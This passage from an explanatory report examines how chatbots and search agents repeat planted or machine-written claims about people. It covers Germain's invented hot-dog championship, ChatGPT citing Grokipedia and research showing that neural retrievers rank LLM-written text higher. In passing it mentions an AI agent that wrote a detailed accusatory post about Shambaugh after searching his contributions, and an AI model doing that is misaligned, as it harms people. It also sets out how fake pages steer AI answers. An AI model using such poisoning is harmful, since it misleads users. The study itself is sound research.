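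Germain's other hoax, a list of the best hula-hooping traffic police, held up better. He had invented all of the officers. In Scientific American's podcast interview with him, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for them. Google's AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who directed traffic with hoops, and an Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami. Most of the press attention had gone to the hot dogs. This was only one search, but it suggests that answers about hot dogs improved because that topic got attention, rather than because checking had improved in general.

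In the same interview, Germain described the closest thing this test has to a control. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a page claiming that she had won a later hot-dog contest in Paris, but Google or ChatGPT (Germain couldn't remember which) still answered that he was the champion. Germain thought this was mainly because more pages supported him, including his own BBC article, which had repeated his claim to say it was false. If he's right, a false claim is easiest to establish when nobody else has written about the subject, and a denial can strengthen the claim it denies, as may have happened with Shambaugh's rebuttal.

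Germain said that when he contacted the companies, they told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Google then revised its spam policies on 15 May 2026 to make clear that they apply to AI-generated answers in its search engine, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. The definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", and sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, linked the new wording to the BBC's investigation. Google said it had only clarified rules it already enforced.

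The policy would have covered Roose's clean-up, because it forbids hiding text from visitors to manipulate search engines. It's less clear that it would cover an attack like the one on Shambaugh. The rules target techniques for deceiving users or gaming the search engine, and someone can openly publish a single post with a grievance without using any. Google objects to mass-produced pages that offer little value to users, however they were made, but it doesn't forbid machine-written pages as such. The policy governs only Google Search, so it gives Reyes no remedy if ChatGPT or Claude repeats an accusation.

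### Grokipedia as a source

The Guardian's test is the only one of the three in which a machine wrote the source, Grokipedia. Elon Musk's company xAI launched this online encyclopedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Its articles come from xAI's chatbot, Grok, which in many cases started from Wikipedia's text and generated more. Readers can suggest changes but can't edit the articles. Grokipedia had already been criticized for citing neo-Nazi forums, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*.

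In January 2026 the Guardian put just over a dozen questions to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the month before. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times. *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk's Grokipedia in Factual Answers*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the citations appeared in answers on fairly obscure matters, such as Iran's Basij paramilitary force and the ownership of powerful Iranian foundations, but not in answers about HIV/AIDS or the attack on the US Capitol. Engadget adds that ChatGPT also did not cite Grokipedia when asked about media bias against Donald Trump.

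One of the nine involved Sir Richard Evans, a British historian who served as an expert witness when the Holocaust denier David Irving sued for libel. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on Evans and repeated claims about his role in the trial. *When AI cites AI! ChatGPT starts citing Elon Musk's Grokipedia for answers* (Divya, 2026) reports that the Guardian had previously debunked those claims. There is plenty of reliable writing about both Evans and the trial, so good sources about a person don't guarantee that a chatbot will use them when someone asks about a detail.

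In another answer, ChatGPT made stronger claims than Wikipedia does about the Iranian government's links to the telecoms company MTN-Irancell, following the machine-written encyclopedia instead. ChatGPT may prefer that encyclopedia, but it may also never have opened the Wikipedia article, or may have favoured whichever page gave the more definite answer. The Guardian's test can't distinguish between these explanations.

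OpenAI told the Guardian that ChatGPT draws on a "broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints" and applies safety filters to reduce the risk of showing links associated with severe harms. In a further comment, reported in The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk's Grokipedia*, it said that citations let users judge how reliable a source is. This leaves the checking to users. Germain told Scientific American that people rarely click the links. Anyone who did would also have to know that a chatbot writes Grokipedia. OpenAI did not say in either reply whether ChatGPT should treat an AI-written encyclopedia differently from one that people write.

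### How common Grokipedia citations are

Grokipedia is not one of ChatGPT's main sources, although ChatGPT cited it nine times in the Guardian's test of just over a dozen questions. The search-marketing company Ahrefs ran 13.6 million prompts and found Grokipedia in about 263,000 of ChatGPT's responses, or 1.9%. English-language Wikipedia appeared in nearly 2.9 million, about 11 times as many. The Guardian's much higher rate probably reflects its choice of questions, since, as The News International notes, chatbots tend to cite Grokipedia on niche and highly specific queries.

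Profound, another marketing company, put Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's daily citations far lower, at 0.01% to 0.02%. Ahrefs counted responses and Profound counted citations, but that can't explain the whole gap, because a typical response would need roughly 100 to 200 citations for both figures to describe the same set of conversations. Ahrefs must have asked quite different questions from those in Profound's data. Neither figure measures how often Grokipedia comes up when people ask about a person.

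The same data showed that Gemini, AI Overviews, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity also cited Grokipedia, though less often than ChatGPT did. By October 2026, according to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), Ahrefs was counting 356,200 AI citations for Grokipedia against 24.9 million for Wikipedia, a ratio of one to 70. The January ratio covered only ChatGPT responses, so comparing the two doesn't show whether chatbots now cite Grokipedia less.

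In August 2026, Masnick and Moody reported on an investigation by the legal publication Lawfare in *grokipedia*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt. Lawfare found that the encyclopedia Grokipedia had stopped processing suggested edits in April without announcing it. To rule out that the site was only avoiding sensitive subjects, Lawfare's writers suggested adding the undisputed fact that SpaceX had gone public. Their request was still in a queue with identical ones that other users had made weeks earlier. For a person with an error in their entry, this is worse than having no entry, because chatbots can still cite the page and the official way of fixing it doesn't work.

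In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Bill Adair (2026) looked at Grokipedia's articles about himself that November. He was critical, but he also thought Grokipedia showed that AI is good at finding obscure details online. That would help explain why chatbots cite it on niche questions. Grokipedia may cover a detail that Wikipedia's volunteers never did, and a search agent looking for that detail will use what it can find.

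### What the tests say about sympathy

None of the three tests gives reason to think that chatbots favour other AIs. People wrote most of the coverage that seems to have damaged Roose's reputation, and a person wrote the page that called Germain a champion. Only the Guardian's result could reflect a preference for an AI author, but Grokipedia's coverage of obscure subjects is a simpler explanation. The result also doesn't fit self-preference in the narrow sense, because ChatGPT and Grok come from different companies.

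The tests couldn't have detected sympathy because none of them compared a machine-written page with a matching human-written one. Germain could have made that comparison with little effort by inventing two equally obscure contests, writing up one himself, having a chatbot write up the other, and asking each system about both several dozen times. He would also have needed authorship labels on some of the pages to separate sympathy from style preference.

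One strength of Germain's test was that he invented a championship. Chatbots can produce false claims about people with no source at all. In 2023, as Krueger and Osler recount, ChatGPT falsely stated that the legal scholar Jonathan Turley had been accused of sexual harassment, and cited a Washington Post article that doesn't exist. If a chatbot makes an ordinary accusation against Reyes, it can be hard to tell whether the accusation came from the blog post or the chatbot made it up. But no chatbot would have come up with the South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship by itself, so when three of them mentioned it, Germain knew where they had got it. The Guardian had no such invented detail to trace. Grokipedia took much of its text from Wikipedia, and some of the claims for which ChatGPT cited Grokipedia were also available elsewhere.

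## Whether search ranks machine-written pages higher

Grokipedia is the best known of many websites written by language models. To estimate how many, *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) sampled sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and from Bing's search results. It counted sites where a language model wrote most or all of the informational prose, such as news, guides and product descriptions, with little human input.

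Their program takes 15 pages from each site. It strips out menus, footers and other repeated text, discards pages with too little English prose, and runs the rest through Binoculars, an open-source detector that scores how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Binoculars is often wrong about single pages. But if one source wrote the whole site, the correct scores should outnumber the wrong ones, so a simple classifier labels the site based on the distribution of all 15 scores.

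The researchers measured the program's error rate on sites whose authorship they knew. They used 10,000 sites archived in 2014 as human writing, and had eight language models replace the main text on 1,172 such sites to produce machine writing. The program wrongly flagged about 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed about 1.5% of the machine-written ones. It also flagged under 1% of sites whose text a model had only polished.

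Of 117,069 Common Crawl sites archived since 2020, 7.3% were mostly machine-written. The share rose from 2.0% among sites that first appeared in late 2022 to 25.0% among those from early 2025. The headline figure of 20.9%, for January to July 2026, seems to come from the same series, so it describes new sites better than the web as a whole. In Bing's results for how-to questions in 2025, 13.6% of sites were mostly machine-written, and 63.5% of searches returned at least one such site in the top 20.

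These figures are lower bounds, because Binoculars fails on text from recent models. In September 2026, He and Govindan made 67 sites with the AI website builder Wix, and their program detected none of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, though they made only seven with each. The apparent dip since early 2025 may therefore exist only because newer models are harder to detect. Pangram, a commercial detector, made no mistakes on 1,320 pages, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000.

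The definition matters a lot too. Ahrefs, the marketing company that counted Grokipedia citations, reported in 2025 that 74% of new web pages "include" AI content, a much looser criterion. He and Govindan object that studies of this kind rely on detectors of unknown accuracy or on unrepresentative sites. Their own method classifies whole sites, so it would miss a single AI-written accusation on a person's blog, and it does not classify sites with fewer than 15 usable pages.

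They also found that bylines don't reliably show whether a person wrote an article. One employee benefits site kept the same author's name while its articles apparently changed from human to machine writing. Eighteen other sites, which shared an owner, each credited every article to one invented person with an AI-generated portrait. A search agent could read these pages in full and still mistake them for a person's work.

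### How a retriever compares a query with a page

Older retrievers, such as TF-IDF and its successor BM25, match words. They give a page credit for each query word it contains, and more credit for rare words, so "Reyes" counts for far more than "the". Neural retrievers turn the query and the page into embeddings, lists of several hundred numbers that represent what a text means. They score the page by how well the two lists match, often by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

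Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. If the embedding of the recruiter's query is (0.6, 0.8) and that of a blog post accusing Dana Reyes is (0.8, 0.6), the post scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Suppose a language model then rewords the post without changing the accusation, and this changes the post's embedding to (0.7, 0.7). The new score is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.98, so the reworded post ranks above the original.

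### Pairs of passages with the same meaning

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happens systematically. The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and 109,739 Wikipedia passages with the instruction "Please rewrite the following text". They also had ChatGPT rewrite the abstracts. Neither model saw the search queries, so neither could tailor its text to them.

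The researchers and their colleagues then compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. They judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in all of the abstract pairs and 98% of the Wikipedia pairs. They found no difference in writing quality in 86% and 90% of the pairs, respectively. The sample was small and the judges weren't independent, but the results are reasonable evidence that the rewrites kept the meaning.

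Next, the researchers mixed the originals with the rewrites and ran the queries. They scored each ranking twice, first counting only the human version as the right answer and then only the machine version. The score, NDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the right passage gets closer to the top. To measure the bias, they divided the difference between the two scores by their mean:

relative Δ = (human − machine) / ½(human + machine) × 100%

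For example, if the human versions score 0.30 and the machine versions 0.36, the difference is −0.06 and the mean is 0.33, which gives −18%. A negative figure means that the machine versions rank higher. These were the results with Llama 2's rewrites:

| Retriever | Type | Abstracts, first place only | Wikipedia, first place only | Abstracts, top five | Wikipedia, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
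| TF-IDF | Word matching | +25.6% | +70.5% | +6.5% | +26.7% |
| BM25 | Word matching | +23.9% | +16.5% | +6.8% | +8.1% |
| ANCE | Neural | −47.0% | −26.9% | −14.2% | −9.4% |
| BERM | Neural | −37.0% | −51.8% | −13.5% | −20.5% |
| TAS-B | Neural | −45.3% | −7.1% | −9.7% | −2.4% |
| Contriever | Neural | −25.5% | −22.6% | −5.5% | −6.5% |

All four neural retrievers favoured the machine versions, and both word-matching methods favoured the human ones. The percentages can make the gap look bigger than it is. Over 300 queries about the abstracts, ANCE ranked the human version of the right passage first about 46 times, the machine version about 74 times, and a different passage the other 180 or so times. The top-five percentages are much smaller, and they are probably more relevant to a search agent, which usually receives several results at once.

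Dai and colleagues suggest that word matching favours the originals because people also wrote the queries, and rewriting replaces some of the words that the originals and queries share. But when ChatGPT rewrote the abstracts, BM25 ranked the originals and the rewrites first equally often. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes word-matching methods as varying in which kind of text they favour.

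Even when the first search uses word matching, a neural model often reorders the results, and this can bring the bias back. BM25, a word-matching method, favored the human versions of abstracts for first place (+23.9%), but when the researchers had a model called monoT5 reorder its top hundred abstracts, the ranking strongly favored Llama 2's versions (−67.3%).

### Perplexity as the proposed cause

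Dai and colleagues noticed that the rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals, meaning their text was more predictable. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rewrites rank higher because neural retrievers score predictable text as more relevant.

Their first experiment varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks less likely words. When Llama 2 rewrote passages at lower temperatures, their average perplexity fell and the average relevance score that ANCE gave them rose. The correlation was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections tested. But a higher temperature can also subtly change what a text says, which could lower its score.

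Wang and colleagues therefore tried to isolate the effect of perplexity with a two-stage regression. The first stage estimates how much a machine rewrite lowers perplexity on average. The second uses that estimate to calculate how much the relevance score changes per unit of perplexity. For example, if rewriting a passage lowers its perplexity by 2 and raises its relevance score by 0.1, each extra unit of perplexity lowers the score by 0.05.

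They ran this for six retrievers on three collections. In 10 of the 18 combinations, higher perplexity significantly lowered the score. In six others the effect was in the same direction but wasn't significant, and in two it was reversed.

A bigger problem than the mixed results is that the method assumes rewriting affects the score only through perplexity. Rewriting also changes the vocabulary, the length and the order of ideas. If any of these helps a passage rank, the regression attributes that effect to perplexity. The test can't verify the assumption, so its estimate of perplexity's effect holds only if the assumption is true.

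Wang and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument. Many neural retrievers start as language models that learn to fill in missing words, then learn to match queries with passages. Each task has a gradient, which describes how small changes to a passage's embedding would change the model's error. The researchers proved that, under simplifying assumptions, every entry in the matching task's gradient is a positive multiple of the same entry in the word-filling task's gradient. A change that makes a passage easier to predict would then also make it score as more relevant. One assumption is that learning to match queries leaves the link between embeddings and words intact, which may not be true of real retrievers.

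They proposed a correction that needs no retraining:

corrected score = original score − β × perplexity

Here β is the estimated effect of one unit of perplexity. It is usually negative, so the correction adds more to the scores of pages with higher perplexity. With β at −0.05, a human passage with a score of 0.90 and a perplexity of 6 rises to 1.20. A machine rewrite with a score of 1.00 and a perplexity of 4 also rises to 1.20, so it no longer ranks above the human passage.

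The correction was hard to calibrate. On one set of general web queries, it reduced TAS-B's bias from −49.2% to −10.0% but moved ANCE's from −21.0% to +35.0%, a preference for human text. On a collection of scientific papers, it moved ANCE's bias from −1.6% to +26.3%. Accuracy usually fell by less than two points, though one retriever lost nearly eight on a medical collection. The size of the correction also doesn't depend on who wrote the page. If Reyes posted a rebuttal full of stock phrases, the correction would boost it less than a rambling attack with spelling mistakes.

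### Training data as the cause

All four neural retrievers that Dai and colleagues tested had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested retrievers before and after that training. Before training on MS MARCO, Contriever favoured human versions for first place by 19.9% on the abstracts and 17.7% on Wikipedia. Afterwards, it favoured machine versions by 25.5% and 22.6%.

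When Xion and Nejdl instead trained the original Contriever on human-written Wikipedia passages, it favoured human text by 96.4%. When they used the machine-written versions of those passages, it favoured machine text by 49.7%. Since a change of training data can reverse the bias, it seems unlikely to be inherent in neural retrieval.

They also tested the perplexity explanation using each retriever's own internal representation of the text. If retrievers favor predictable text, they should usually give the more predictable version in a pair the higher score. On the abstracts, Contriever did so only 42.2% of the time before MS MARCO training and 46.1% after, both below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers got these figures by attaching the word-predicting part of an older language model to the retriever, a method that may not measure predictability very well. Even so, the results count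 against perplexity as the main cause.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of 13 retrievers on 14 collections. It measured the shares of the top five results held by human and machine text, giving higher places more weight. Each of the five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels like those in MS MARCO gave machine text the larger share on all 14 collections, though some of the differences were too small to be significant. Results for general-purpose embedding models were mixed. GTE favoured machine text on 13 of the 14 collections, while BCE favoured human text on 12.

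One proposed explanation is that retrievers learn a shortcut from their training labels. In the MS MARCO dataset, passages that people marked as relevant tend to have lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest, and so does machine-written text. A retriever that learns what relevant passages usually look like will therefore score machine-written text somewhat higher because it resembles them. On this account, the bias comes from the human labels, without the retriever recognizing that a machine wrote the text.

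Both papers describe the effect of MS MARCO training as more consistent than it is in their figures. In Xion and Nejdl, three of the eight before-and-after comparisons for first place shifted away from machine text, each from a very strong initial preference for it. Huang and colleagues' results include similar exceptions. The training seems to move retrievers towards a moderate preference for machine text, wherever they start. In the larger study, the three retrievers that the researchers trained themselves favoured machine text in 38 of 42 cases after training.

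Perplexity still appears to play a tiny part. Across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.021 to −0.033 between perplexity and relevance score, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. They acknowledge that other features of the text may matter and that relevance training is probably not the only cause.

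Their simplest remedy is to remove the part of each embedding that changes with rewording. In the two-number example, rewording moved the post from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.7), a shift in the direction (−0.1, 0.1). If we remove whatever part of each embedding lies in that direction, both versions become (0.7, 0.7) and score 0.98. The researchers estimated the direction for real retrievers by averaging the shift over 1,100 pairs. Across five collections, removing it eliminated 90% of ANCE's average bias but only a third of the bias in a newer retriever, DRAGON.

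### When machine-written pages outnumber the originals

These experiments set each human passage against one machine-written passage, but on the real web someone can generate 20. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), who work for the search engine company Naver, simulated this in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* with 1,000 questions from MS MARCO. For each question, they collected ten pages from Google, then added machine-written pages one at a time until there were 20.

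In the first scenario, a small language model, GPT-5-nano, wrote each new page by combining several of the Google pages and adding keywords, as a content farm might. The researchers ranked the pages with BM25 and, separately, with GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano also answered the questions, using the top ten results.

| Machine-written share of all pages | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, GPT-5-nano | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, GPT-5-nano |
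|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

At the end, machine-written pages made up two-thirds of the pool and about four-fifths of the top ten. The answers were about as accurate as before, so someone checking only accuracy wouldn't have noticed that most of the evidence had changed. Yu and colleagues call this the first stage of "retrieval collapse", in which sources become less diverse while the system appears healthy.

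This is weak evidence that the rankers favoured machine writing for its style, because the pages' keywords and content explain the result more simply. The new pages had extra keywords, drew on several sources, and contained the right answer more often than the Google pages (66.8% against 51.7%). BM25 also ranked them higher, although it had generally ranked human text higher when Dai and colleagues tested it on pairs of human and machine texts with the same meaning.

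The second scenario supports this. GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait without using the Google pages, then replaced facts in it with plausible errors. When these pages made up two-thirds of the pool, they filled only 19.0% of the top ten when BM25 ranked the results and less than 0.1% when GPT-5-nano did. With BM25, the share of correct answers fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, even though the answers almost never cited the false pages. So pages written by the same model could dominate the results or be almost absent from them, depending on their content.

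A language model might not filter out a false accusation about Reyes. The test questions had known answers, and ten Google pages were available to contradict the errors, but there may be no page that contradicts the accusation. If other sites use a chatbot to rewrite the original post, her situation is closer to the first scenario. Twenty rewrites would contain no more evidence than one, but they could fill the top ten results and look like independent confirmation.

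### What commercial search engines do

None of this measures how Google or Bing would rank an AI's blog post. Commercial engines also consider links from other sites, a site's reputation and signs of spam, and they keep secret how they combine these factors. Any one of the factors could outweigh a small difference between embeddings. A new blog with no links to it would start at a disadvantage whether a person or an AI wrote it.

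The most direct evidence comes from the 2025 Bing results that He and Govindan collected. Sites with mostly machine-written text had a median rank of 12 and an average rank of 11.7, compared with 11 and 11.2 for other sites. Bing doesn't seem to have favoured the machine-written sites or pushed them down much. But the comparison covers only how-to questions and sites that reached the top 20. Even if Bing's spam filters had kept out nine in ten machine-written sites, the rest could still have ranked about as well as other sites. The sites also differed in much more than authorship, unlike the matched passages in the laboratory studies.

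How much a bias matters also depends on which other pages compete for the same places in the results. A post that is the only page on its subject, like Germain's hot-dog ranking, will probably appear whether or not the search system favors machine text. The bias could matter more once Reyes publishes a rebuttal, because two pages would then address the same accusation, and an agent that opens only one might get the AI's polished version instead of hers. She could ask a chatbot to rewrite the rebuttal, but that might raise its rank with some retrievers and lower it with others.

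A search company could test for the bias by rewriting pages in its own index and checking where they rank. Outsiders would find this harder because search engines often filter out near-duplicates. If they published human and machine versions of the same text on similar new sites, one version might disappear regardless of who wrote it.

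## Which sources language models favour

If an agent receives two pages that disagree about Dana Reyes, it may favour one because of its content, its fit with the question or the site it comes from. Researchers call it source preference when a model favours information because of the site or outlet behind it. Source preference, rather than sympathy, could also explain why an agent repeats AI-written claims. For instance, an agent might repeat a claim from Grokipedia because it treats encyclopedias as reliable, rather than because an AI wrote it.

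### Relevance against signs of credibility

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, used GPT-4 to write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages on both sides and extracted the most relevant passage from each page. Then they gave a model the question with one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded its answer. They tested each passage against at least five opposing passages, showing each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate was the share of these tests in which the model's answer matched the passage's side.

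The models, which included LLaMA-2 Chat, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, are now several generations old. All except GPT-4 clearly favoured passages whose embeddings were closer to the question's. Readability made no difference, and perplexity had at most a small effect.

The researchers also had a Claude model edit the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective left the win rate about the same or lowered it, compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Opening the passage with a line stating the question it was about raised the win rate substantially. Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore signs of credibility that matter to people.

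The tests covered only cues within the text and left out web addresses, dates and headings, so the results don't show whether a newspaper's name would have influenced the models. Ignoring a reference that another language model has just inserted also isn't obviously a mistake.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) report that newer models do respond to signs of rigour. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure such as customer retention. When one source disagreed with the other three and gave only a number, the models named it the most credible in 7% to 36% of trials. When it also described a plausible method, they named it the most credible in 62% to 98% of trials.

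The models didn't check the numbers that came with the method, however. In some trials the source added an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error far too narrow for its sample of 2,400. The models still picked it as most credible 76% to 100% of the time. Yet when the researchers showed them the claim with the narrow margin by itself and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. (They also criticised every valid claim under that prompt, so they weren't good at telling the two apart.)

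Pradhan and Goley report that warning the models produced only blanket scepticism, but their figures for GPT-5.4 suggest a more selective response. They measure a dissenting source's influence on a scale from 0, where the model's estimate follows the other sources, to 1, where it follows the dissenter. A checklist of statistical errors cut the dissenter's influence from 0.48 to 0.26 when its statistics were impossible, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 when they were valid. However, the checklist named the exact errors to look for, which a recruiter wouldn't know in advance.

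The two experiments differ too much to show that models have changed since 2024. But the newer results suggest that an accusation against Reyes that includes dates, file names and line counts might persuade an agent more than a bare insult would, whether or not the details are right. The post about Shambaugh had this kind of detail because the agent that wrote it had gone through his past contributions.

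### A site's reputation against the model's own memory

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models give more weight to reliable sites. They asked 13 models, none newer than GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. After each answer, they told the model that a named news site had given a different number, and asked again. They used 132 real sites that already had reliability ratings.

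The models changed their answers about as much for less reliable sites as for more reliable ones. When the researchers compared two such sites on the same question, the models moved further for the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time, barely above chance. The size of the change was more correlated with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), but both correlations were very weak.

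Larger and newer models were better at keeping correct answers, but no better at distinguishing between sites. Part of the problem was that the models could judge a site's reliability but made little use of this when answering. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site's reliability before answering again, the ratings correlated moderately with existing ones (0.41). Rating the sites first also made the models somewhat more responsive to reliability, though the correlation was still only 0.09.

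### Preferences among outlets and platforms

Source names matter much more when a model has to choose between competing items. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Phi-4 and several small versions of Llama and Qwen. It measured their preferences among news outlets, academic journals and conferences, and shopping sites.

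They did this in two ways. In the direct test, they named two sources and asked the model which was better, for example which had higher journalistic standards. In the indirect test, they gave the model two versions of a news story with the same meaning, attributed each to a different outlet, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. They repeated this across pairs of outlets and in both orders, then ranked the outlets by how often the model chose them. If only the content had mattered, every outlet would have been chosen about half the time.

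The larger models had strong preferences, especially among news outlets, and their rankings of outlets correlated strongly with one another. The smallest models had weak preferences and agreed less. Khan and colleagues suggest that the agreement comes from training on much of the same web text. Two models built on the same version of Llama had markedly different preferences, so later training affects preferences too.

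A preference in the indirect test may be reasonable, because when two stories have the same content, the outlet's name is the only evidence of journalistic standards. The models' preferences also varied with the subject. They chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine, but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision.

The researchers then tried real articles, where the content differed. For each of 3,855 news events, the model chose among three articles from AllSides, a site that pairs coverage from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Most of the larger models chose the left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the outlets' names. When the researchers swapped the names, the models still tended to choose by name, so a right-leaning outlet's article was chosen more often under a left-leaning outlet's name.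 Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the lean.

Some of the results were unexplained. In one test, Khan and colleagues replaced the outlets' names with credentials such as follower counts. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but favoured those with more when choosing between stories. Models also often treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the number of years or the founding date. In another test, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on X, apparently because it didn't associate the handle with the service. Impersonators could exploit this, since a convincing name may influence a model more than a genuine account does.

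The researchers checked whether models favour outlets whose names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training data. They don't. Fox News often appeared near the phrase but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared near it less often and ranked high. But the test counted praise and criticism alike, so an article accusing an outlet of having no journalistic standards would add to its count. The result therefore doesn't rule out that models learned their preferences from what people wrote about each outlet.

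In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly downloadable models two conflicting claims about a fictional person, building or event, each attributed to a different kind of source. They invented the sources too, because real outlets have politics and histories, which make it hard to tell whether a model favours newspapers in general or just the BBC. Most of the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

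These results are compatible with the weak effects that Ashkinaze and colleagues found. In their experiment, a site's name competed with the model's own memory of the answer. The name can matter more when the model has no memory of an obscure fact. A question about Reyes is closer to that situation, since a model is unlikely to have learned anything about her in training.

### When a preferred site beats a better item

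Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, looked for the same effect in live web searches. They gave 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers to 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash but no version of Claude. The models wrote their own queries and picked from up to ten results, each with a title, some content and a web address.

To separate the effect of the site from the quality of its items, the researchers had another language model judge which of the user's requirements each item met, with all site names removed. They compared items that met exactly the same requirements but came from different sites. They also rotated each list so that every item appeared once in each position.

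Every model favoured some sites and avoided others. The researchers scored each site by how much more often a model would select its items than an average site's. All 12 models favoured Walmart, by 11 to 25 percentage points, and ten favoured Booking.com, while half of them avoided Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences.

They then looked at pairs in which one item met all the same requirements as the other, plus one more. Someone might ask for a black wireless keyboard, for example, and get one result that is both black and wireless and another that is only wireless. These were the median rates at which agents picked the worse item, counting only cases where they picked exactly one of the two:

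| Site of the worse item | Site of the better item | Worse item won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

The 68% probably overstates the effect of a site's name. Song and colleagues used the same runs to decide which sites were preferred and to count these wins. If Walmart's listings were better in a way the requirements missed, such as clearer descriptions, the method would label Walmart as preferred and its items would win more often, even if its name had no effect.

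They therefore ran two more tests in which the items stayed the same. In the first, they hid the web addresses and masked the site names in the text, then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of favoured sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models tested, the web address alone accounted for over 80% of the change. These shifts are modest compared with the original median scores among the most common sites, which were +15 for favoured sites and −18 for avoided ones. The figures cover different sets of sites, but the comparison suggests that much of the original preference came from the listings themselves.

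The second test compared two items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site. The researchers swapped the site labels without changing the items' content. Agents chose a product 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it carried the preferred site's label. The increase was 9 to 21 points for papers and 3 to 24 for hotels, though the hotel result could have been chance for three models. The site's name therefore affects agents' choices on its own, and the effect is large when they choose between only two products.

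### Two proposed causes and their remedies

Song and colleagues propose that models learn to use a site's name as a shortcut. Developers often train a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one in each pair. If the better response usually involves the same site, the model may learn to favour that site instead of checking the item.

They tested this on three small models with invented shops, such as "Kelto" and "Varnis". Before training, the models chose each shop about half the time. The researchers then trained them on 5,000 pairs of products in which one shop sold the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, when both products were equally good, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time. When the shop had sold the better product in 20% of the training pairs, the models chose it 25% to 29% of the time.

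This shows that training can create a source preference, but not that it created the ones in commercial models, whose training data isn't public. Training may also reduce such a preference. The three models initially chose Amazon over rival shops 54% to 63% of the time, but only 50% to 52% of the time after training in which Amazon had the better product in exactly half of the pairs.

The other proposed cause is missing information. When a user asked for something under a certain price and the listing gave no price, agents sometimes reasoned that a preferred shop usually has low prices. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested. Tulu-3-8B's choice of the preferred shop fell from 88% to 59%, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell only from 96% to 94%, so the missing price can't have been the main reason for Qwen's preference.

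Since an agent often can't get the missing information, the researchers also tried changing its instructions. Telling models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices made almost no difference. Telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. But this replaces one assumption with another that might be false, and whoever writes the instruction has to know in advance which shop the model favours less.

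### What deployed chatbots cite

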